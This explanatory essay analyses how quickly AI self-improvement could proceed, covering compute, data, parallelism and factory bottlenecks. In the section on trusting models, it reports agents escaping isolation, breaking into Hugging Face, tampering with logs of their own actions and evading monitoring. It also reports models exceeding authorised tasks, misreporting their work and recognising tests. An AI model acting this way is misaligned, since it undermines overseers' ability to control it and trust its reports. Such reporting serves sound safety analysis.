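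Long attempts also yield little information for the computation they need. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can learn about three bits from each token during most of pre-training. A task that it can only pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long the attempt. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half uses around a million tokens, so the model would get about a millionth as much information as in pre-training from the same computation. For projects that take a month, each attempt would provide at most one bit a month.

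Ord cautions that these are upper limits on the amount of information and don't measure its value. Learning whether a program works may be worth far more to a future AI researcher than learning the exact wording of an internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit, so that an attempt provides more than one bit. Reinforcement learning has already brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where short tasks with clear answers are plentiful. If AI research depends on judgement that can be assessed only after weeks, training models in it will be slower.

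### Improving a model without retraining it

Since full training runs are slow, the fastest takeoffs depend on improving an existing model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for doing this and measures each gain by the extra training computation needed to match it.

Most of the techniques reviewed brought gains of more than fivefold on at least one test, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. The table gives four examples.

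| Technique | Gain in training computation | Extra training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9-fold on many tests | none | 10-fold |
| Training it to use tools such as a calculator | over 20-fold on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1 per cent | unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose | over 26-fold on a mathematics test | 0.05 per cent | 200-fold |
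| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5-fold in science, over 67-fold in mathematics | 10 per cent | unchanged |

On the chips used for a 100-day training run, 0.1 per cent of the run's computation takes less than two and a half hours, and 10 per cent takes ten days. But if a technique makes each answer take 200 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a two-hundredth as many AI researchers during a takeoff, and the better answers may not make up for having fewer researchers.

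The review is from 2023 and relies on other researchers' published results, so Davidson and colleagues place little confidence in any single estimate. Since then, post-training has become a much larger part of AI development. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an unofficial account, industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. *Trends in AI* shows a similar shift across the industry. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

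This is good evidence that AI can improve considerably on a fixed base model. It is weaker evidence for a takeoff within weeks, since the gains took a year and a half. They also required more and more computation and a steady supply of new tasks, many of which people had to build. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks need more attempts and that each attempt is slower, so post-training saves less time as it grows.

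Developers can also avoid retraining by reducing the computation needed to run the finished model (inference). Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits. But the possible savings are limited. Going from 16 bits per weight to one would make the model at most 16 times smaller, and most models would stop working long before that. If a program already uses a quarter of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most four times as fast. Larger savings generally require training a different model.

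Better tools and prompts run into a similar limit, because they draw on abilities the model already has. A model that can't recognise a promising research idea won't gain much from generating a hundred ideas and choosing among them. Some gains also overlap. In the 2023 review, training on scientific text gave a gain of over 67-fold in mathematics and about fivefold in science. Adding a vote among several answers raised the gain in mathematics to over 2,000-fold, but the gain in science only to a little over sixfold. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much improvement all such techniques could provide together.

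A new base model can make further gains possible, since many techniques work only once a model is large enough. But techniques that a laboratory already uses don't produce the same gain again. Suppose each new model is ten times as good as the last, and post-training makes the first one another five times better. If the same techniques work equally well on every later model, four training runs produce a 50,000-fold improvement (10⁴ × 5). The improvement would be 6.25 million-fold (50⁴) only if researchers found a new fivefold gain for every model.

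## Can more AI researchers and more chips make research cycles shorter?

Training is only one stage of a research cycle. After full automation, a laboratory could speed up the other stages by running more copies of its AI researchers, making each copy think faster, or running more experiments. All three require chips, but they shorten a cycle in different ways.

### Millions of copies

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. Dividing 10¹³ by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan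 and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI able to match top researchers will cost no more to run than today's models, but it may cost more. Ord guesses that an attempt at a 90-minute task takes about a million tokens. At that rate, a working day would take about five million tokens and the workforce would be around 2 million, the bottom of the range. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to this workforce, leaving none for its customers.

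If a laboratory replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI ones, it would have 10,000 times as many researchers, but its research would speed up by less than that. In the research equation, the exponent λ determines how much the extra researchers help. Research would speed up about 250-fold if λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, but only about 16-fold if λ is 0.3. Both estimates apply the equation far outside the range economists have observed, since no field has ever gained researchers at that rate.

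λ is below 1 partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes. Copies of one AI model are especially prone to this because they share weights and tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, since artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

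People in large teams also spend more time keeping one another informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering by which the amount of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form almost 500,000. AI researchers should need less of this communication than people do, because a new copy can start with everything another copy knows and read that copy's code and experiment logs directly. But the copies would still have to agree on who tries what, and many would have to wait for a result before deciding what to do next.

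### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for computations to finish. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in 0.9 days, so the cycle takes 10.9 days. That is about nine times as fast, not a hundred. The general formula is:

cycle length = thinking time ÷ gain in thinking speed + waiting time

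Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In 1967, Gene Amdahl described how the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much faster the program can run with more processors. The table applies the law to 100-day cycles with different amounts of waiting.

| Waiting time in the original cycle | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
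|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10.9 days | 2.0 days | 1.1 days |
| 10 days | 19 days | 10.9 days | 10.1 days |
| 50 days | 55 days | 50.5 days | 50.05 days |

If a research cycle includes ten days of waiting, increasing AI thinking speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed shortens the cycle by less than a day. Forecasters who disagree tenfold about thinking speed can therefore expect almost the same cycle length, but if they disagree about waiting time, their estimates of cycle length will differ by almost as much.

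More copies can replace faster thinking only if they can divide the work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) argues that some problems, including some in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, need steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred copies can't work on the steps of such a problem all at once, but they could each try a different approach, which helps if the hard part is finding the right one.

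How much time more chips save depends on whether the experiments can run at the same time. If the ten days are spent on ten independent one-day experiments, a laboratory with ten times as many chips could run them all in one day. Together with the faster thinking, this would cut the cycle to 1.9 days. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra chips save no time, but better judgement still could. An AI that knew which half of the experiments to skip would finish the cycle in 5.9 days.

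A laboratory can't avoid this by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion weights, each with only two possible values. Just storing every possible version of it with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible experiments, and they choose better ones after seeing some results.

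### A ceiling on parallel work

The research equation doesn't account for time spent waiting. For any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

Trammell's post summarises a longer paper, "The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D", in which he replaces this assumption. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls anything of this kind parallelization technology. He counts Anthropic's agent teams,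 which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example in AI research.

In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research:

effective research effort = the smaller of (research resources, what parallelization technology can put to use)

If a laboratory has 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000 of them, the rest add nothing until its tools improve. Improving the tools is a research task, so this limit rises as technology advances. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual conclusions about an intelligence explosion hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

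A small change in this rate can make a large difference. In the earlier example, λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and efficiency doubles once a month at the start. The ordinary equation assumes that the useful workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so efficiency reaches infinity after 7.2 months. If the laboratory has already hit the ceiling, and each doubling of efficiency raises the ceiling only 1.74-fold, that takes 18 months. If each doubling raises the ceiling 1.59-fold, efficiency keeps doubling every month, and if the ceiling rises more slowly than that, progress slows down. Trammell doesn't estimate the real rate, which he says researchers have barely studied.

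His result means that AI progress on a fixed stock of chips won't necessarily explode even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, as Ho and Whitfill found in most of their estimates. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because AI copies are much easier to coordinate than people. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent rather than more numerous. A takeoff might therefore go a long way before the ceiling held it back. His argument for a ceiling is strongest against the last part of the accelerating curves, where the workforce grows fastest and the equation produces its most extreme dates.

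### Are chips a substitute for thought?

AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. If a laboratory set aside a data centre with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 2,000 researchers would get 750 chips each, while 20 million would each get one chip for less than two hours a day.

How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs complements if adding more of one helps little without more of the other. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a company with ten taxis can't carry more passengers by putting twenty drivers on the same shift. Inputs are substitutes if a producer can use more of one to make up for less of the other, as a power company can with gas and coal if its plants burn both.

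The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. For taxis and drivers it is close to zero, because the company needs one driver per taxi whatever the wage. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

If thought and compute are complements, research on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, calculates this maximum with a standard economic formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. The table converts his results to σ.

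| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. One study of American manufacturing found about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present speed. Even at that speed, research would produce fewer doublings of efficiency each year, because ideas would become harder to find and each doubling would take more experiments than the last.

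These maximums also depend on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of two-thirds, which lowers the maximum of 32 in the table to about 8.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of having more workers, but not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. He also argues that industries find ways around a shortage over time. If many AI researchers were added suddenly, they might be short of chips at first, then reorganise their work to need fewer. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.

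He finds it implausible that the maximum is below ten times today's speed, and doubts that it is below 30 times. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software, options that a washing-machine factory doesn't have. Laboratories could also concentrate on whichever kind of progress needs the fewest chips, such as better scaffolds or better training data, so a chip shortage would stop them only if it affected every kind of progress.

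For these reasons, Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. But under his own formula, limited compute could slow them noticeably. With a thousand times as much labour, research goes about 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, it goes about 320 times as fast if σ is 1 and 20 times as fast if σ is 0.83. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, despite the limited supply of chips.

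### What laboratories' spending suggests

Economists can estimate σ for AI research from how laboratories respond to prices. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not every company existed for the whole period, so there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and the compute used for research.

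Two analyses of the data gave opposite answers. The simpler one treats research compute itself as the input. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as happens when buyers can substitute one input for another. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, laboratories use 2.58 per cent more compute per employee.

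The other analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory could afford. Although computation became cheaper, the models grew so fast that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories therefore spent a growing share of their money on experiments as these became more expensive relative to researchers, which is what happens when one input cannot easily replace the other. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all.

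If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu calculate that it is possible only if new ideas become *easier* to find as AI improves. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices, since the data can't show a laboratory cutting back on experiments.

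The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. Values below 1 mean that thought and compute are complements, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with so much uncertainty that the true value could also be below 1. The analysis based on frontier-sized experiments gave values near or below zero in every check, but nearly all of the checks make the same assumption about research compute.

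### Do small experiments predict large ones?

The disagreement is mainly about whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Suppose a laboratory's research chips can run ten experiments a year at the scale of its largest model. If better algorithms make all training twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twenty experiments a year on models of the old ability. But if it also uses those algorithms to build a more capable model with the same compute, it can still run only ten a year on models as capable as the new one.

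Small experiments could solve this problem if their results carried over to large models. If each test used a thousandth of the compute, a laboratory could try a thousand ideas with the compute of one full training run. Researchers already extrapolate in this way. Chan and colleagues point to work on scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from a series of much smaller ones. However, a scaling law for one training method doesn't guarantee that a new method that works on a small model will also work on a large one.

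In Whitfill and Wu's model, testing at a fixed fraction of full scale, such as a thousandth, lets a laboratory run more experiments but doesn't affect whether progress can keep accelerating. Sustained acceleration would require tests to keep getting smaller relative to the leading models, or AI researchers to learn more and more from each test. The case for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI getting steadily better at designing and interpreting experiments.

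Davidson sees recent history as evidence that small experiments may be enough to improve algorithms. Over about a decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments close to that size. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

This is a good argument against the claim that progress needs a fixed number of frontier-sized experiments. It is much weaker as evidence about a takeoff without new chips, because researchers' compute grew throughout the period, letting them run more small experiments every year and larger ones too. The historical estimates of r have the same limitation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this past reliance on growing compute among the reasons to doubt that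 AI progress could accelerate by itself.

In *State of play of AI progress*, a post on his site Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become far better than people at programming and finding bugs. He also expects it to succeed 95 per cent of the time at many tasks it now manages only 1 to 5 per cent of the time. But he thinks the software systems it works on will still have largely the same constraints. In the 100-day example, if programming took 30 of the 90 days of thinking, an AI that could write perfect code instantly would shorten the cycle only to 70 days.

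Lambert's argument is a good reason not to infer a takeoff from AI's success at programming. It is weaker once AI can do all the research, including choosing the experiments and judging the results, because then the other 60 days of thinking shrink as well. Lambert's point still holds for the time spent waiting on experiments, if they still take as long and need as many chips.

### How to find out

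Since the existing data fit both views, Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments on research itself. They propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing how well many algorithms that work in small training runs work in larger ones. If most still worked well, a shortage of compute would matter less. They also suggest checking whether past improvements came mainly from the laboratories with the most chips, which would suggest that compute was the bottleneck, or from the same few people as they moved between laboratories, which would point to talent.

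Trammell proposes a test of how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Beyond some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they could raise that limit. The test has to separate this duplication from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would slow down even a small group that worked for long enough. In his full paper, he also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. If they work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

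Universities can afford tests on small models, but these can't show how much compute research needs at the frontier. AI companies already have much of that evidence in their accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Even a few years of such figures from one company would let Whitfill and Wu replace their assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

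## Which steps have to wait for data, factories or people?

Some steps in a cycle are slow because they depend on things outside the computer. A model may need examples that nobody has recorded, a new chip has to go through a factory, and people may want to test a model before they let it work on its successor. Adding more AI researchers can't speed up these steps directly, though the researchers may find ways to do without some of them.

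### Data that nobody has recorded

Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Companies therefore also buy expert demonstrations and build environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is scored. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year.

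Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues that data will slow a software intelligence explosion but won't stop it. Davidson would be surprised if data more than doubled the time the explosion takes. He isn't worried about the quantity of data, because better software can reach the same ability with less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

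Davidson expects more trouble with data quality. So far, developers have improved their data by drawing on skilled people's knowledge. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than every expert, people can't supply better examples, so AI has to produce them itself. It could think about a problem for a long time and train the next model on the result, but this uses scarce compute. Davidson thinks this will work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

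The other difficulty is what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A method that an AI invents comes with none of these. Since current models need far more examples than people do to learn something, an AI could match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions. A laboratory could pay to have AI write the missing examples, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

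Davidson's main argument is that these handicaps are about the same at every stage, so they lengthen every step without changing whether each step is shorter than the last. In the accelerating toy model described earlier, the doublings took 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on, for a total of eight months. If each took 50 per cent longer, the total would be twelve months and progress would still accelerate. But if the delay multiplied the first doubling's length by 1.5 and that multiplier grew by a third with every doubling, each doubling would take three months. If the multiplier grew any faster, progress would slow down. Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant because every new method arrives without a body of writing about it, but he has no measurements to confirm this.

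A step that takes a fixed number of months would slow a takeoff more. If every new model needed four months of fresh recordings of people at work, a laboratory could produce at most three models a year, however clever its AI became. Davidson expects AI to need such recordings mainly after the explosion, when it has to learn jobs it hasn't been trained for. He thinks AI will by then learn from as few examples as people do. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Some companies would refuse to share data that give them an advantage, but an AI company could offer them a high price or a model that works only for them. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

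The sceptics interviewed by Transformer doubt that the explosion would get that far so quickly. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that AI research itself depends on knowledge that is only in people's heads or that would require new studies to obtain. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, the first attempt at training on them would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

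Reed's example concerns chip factories, which a software intelligence explosion could do without. AI laboratories can also study their own researchers much more easily than they can study TSMC's engineers. Davidson concedes part of Reed's point. There is plenty of data on programming but little on research judgement, and he accepts that this could significantly delay the full automation of AI research. Such a delay would postpone the start of a takeoff without lengthening it.

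Their remaining disagreement is about whether automated researchers could invent a method that learns from far fewer examples. Davidson thinks they could. Humans already learn this way, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and learning methods tend to work well outside the field in which they were developed. AlphaZero learned chess and Go with the same algorithm, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Reed suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches to AI. If he is right, the explosion would have to continue with methods that need enormous amounts of data, and human experts would remain scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, already has trouble finding enough people who are good at exposing weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. He says that building environments too quickly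 will produce "slop".

### Fast and slow feedback

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in four hours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited in Transformer, compare it with self-driving cars, which improved through similar repeated practice but took decades. Unlike a chess program, which can lose a million games without hurting anyone, a car has to practise at the speed of traffic and avoid crashing.

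Mathematics and programming are more like chess, because a computer can often check a formal proof or run a program's tests within seconds. If each check takes ten seconds, an AI can go through more than 8,000 rounds of trial and correction in a day, each building on the last. Biology takes longer because cells have to grow and patients have to respond to treatment. If each result takes three months, there are only four rounds in a year. A laboratory can learn more from each round by running many experiments at once, but it still has to wait for the results before planning the next round. Management can be slower and harder to judge, because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun the company to see how a different strategy would have done.

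If AI learned more efficiently, it would need fewer examples in the slow fields to learn what doctors and managers already know, but it would still have to wait for the results of new experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts this limit even though he expects very rapid progress. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

AI could therefore become superhuman in some subjects long before others. Chan and colleagues mention mathematics and computer security as likely early cases, and note that a long gap before general superhuman ability would give society more time to respond. AI research is closer to programming than to medicine, so a takeoff could be short when measured by skill at AI research but long when measured by new medicines.

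An uneven takeoff also has dangers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Biological defence would depend much more on these slow steps than computer security, where attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI.

### Why factories can't turn out a new generation in days

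*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, describes three feedback loops in which AI improves itself by developing better software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. The table gives their very rough estimates of the delay in each loop, the chance that the loop could keep accelerating on its own, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

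| What AI improves | Delay in the loop today | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model, less for post-training | 50 per cent | 12 |
| Chip technology | months to introduce it into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65 per cent | 6 |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80 per cent | 5, using energy captured on Earth |

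The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and chips, is also the most likely to accelerate eventually. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Even a slight improvement in their design then makes the next doubling faster than the last. Software lacks this advantage because each improvement may be harder to find.

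Even if an AI designs a much better chip in an afternoon, it still runs on its old chips until factories make the new ones. Suppose existing factories can make as many chips in a year as a laboratory already owns. They would need six months to double the laboratory's compute if the new chip is twice as good as the old one, and about five weeks if it is ten times as good. These times assume that the factories can make the new chip with the machines they have. Better lithography machines take longer, because companies have to build and install them before factories can use them to make chips.

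New factories need machines made in other factories, and with today's industry that loop takes years. AI could speed up the planning and perhaps the construction, but a takeoff within days couldn't depend on such a slow loop.

These delays could eventually become much shorter. Forethought considers it conceivable that computing capacity could double every day or so. It cites fruit flies, whose population can double in days, with a new brain in each fly. The comparison doesn't prove that factories could copy computer chips that fast, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Even if capacity could eventually double that quickly, slow factories would have to build the first fast ones, so the early cycles would still take months or years.

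How much this matters depends on how far software can go alone. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion improves AI by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. If superintelligence required ten, as in the middle case used earlier, most of the rest would have to come from more and better chips. A takeoff that began with months of extremely fast progress would then continue for years. In a "rapid" scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI can shorten the delays in chip-making before progress stalls. In a "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only once AI has automated the whole chain, including the factories. Forethought finds all three fairly plausible.

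### The time it takes to trust a model

People can also delay a cycle, as they did several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked four other services.

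In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Anthropic had incidents of its own in which models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some training of unreleased models in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

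OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause went further, covering the training, testing and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The company therefore also lost the models' help with research. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access.

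AI did part of the security work during those 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. So this kind of work can also speed up as AI improves. Outside checks were slower. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

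A pause of this length matters more when cycles are short. If all other work stopped for 11 days, a 100-day cycle would take 11 per cent longer, but a ten-day cycle would take more than twice as long. The real pauses caused somewhat less delay than this, because people could go on planning and some training continued in August. But if AI shortened every other stage of a cycle, the longest stage could be people deciding whether to trust the next model.

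OpenAI also cancelled a planned release in late September. It had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its researchers expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on the intended day in October.

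The extra time didn't remove every problem. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra more often fails to mention obstacles it met while working. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. OpenAI released it anyway, with tighter restrictions on security-related requests. A more cautious company might have spent another month on these problems, and a less cautious one might have released GPT-6.1 in October. The length of this step is therefore partly the company's choice, unlike the time a factory needs to print a chip.

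### Could a laboratory skip the wait?

A laboratory can use a model for research without releasing it to the public. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their AI systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. A model that fails the standard for release might still help design its successor, so release dates may be a poor guide to the length of research cycles.

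Competition gives companies a reason to do this and to shorten their checks. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But it paused some of its training that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI remain close rivals, though both have since said that slowing development would make sense.

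A laboratory also needs to be able to trust models that it only uses internally. The Hugging Face attack and the September escape both involved models being used inside OpenAI, so skipping the public release wouldn't have prevented either. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to better AI systems. According to Infobae, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that can monitor and stop the model's tasks before letting more staff use it in Codex, the company's programming tool. A laboratory that skipped these steps would save time until something went wrong, and might then lose more time than it had saved.

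Governments could make some of the waiting compulsory. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider options including independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, and limits on how much AI abilities may increase within a given period. The tests would add an approval to every cycle that produces a new system. The limits would set the length of a takeoff more directly. If regulators allowed AI to double on some measure no more than once every six months, ten doublings would take at least five years, however short the laboratory's cycles were. Such a rule would have to cover models that never leave the laboratory, and rival companies and countries would need a way to check each other's compliance.

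## What have self-improvement loops achieved so far?

AI systems made small contributions to AI research before anyone ran them in repeated improvement loops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites two early examples: a 2016 system that found better ways to adjust a network's weights during training, and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Since 2025, several systems have worked through many rounds of improvement, and their developers have published some figures on how long a round takes and how much improvement it produces.

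### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

In each cycle, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then tries ten tasks, and moves on to larger sets of up to 200 if it does well. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later cycles can start from any version in it. This lets the search recover from bad changes. In cycles 4 and 56, a change lowered the score, but later changes on the same branch produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

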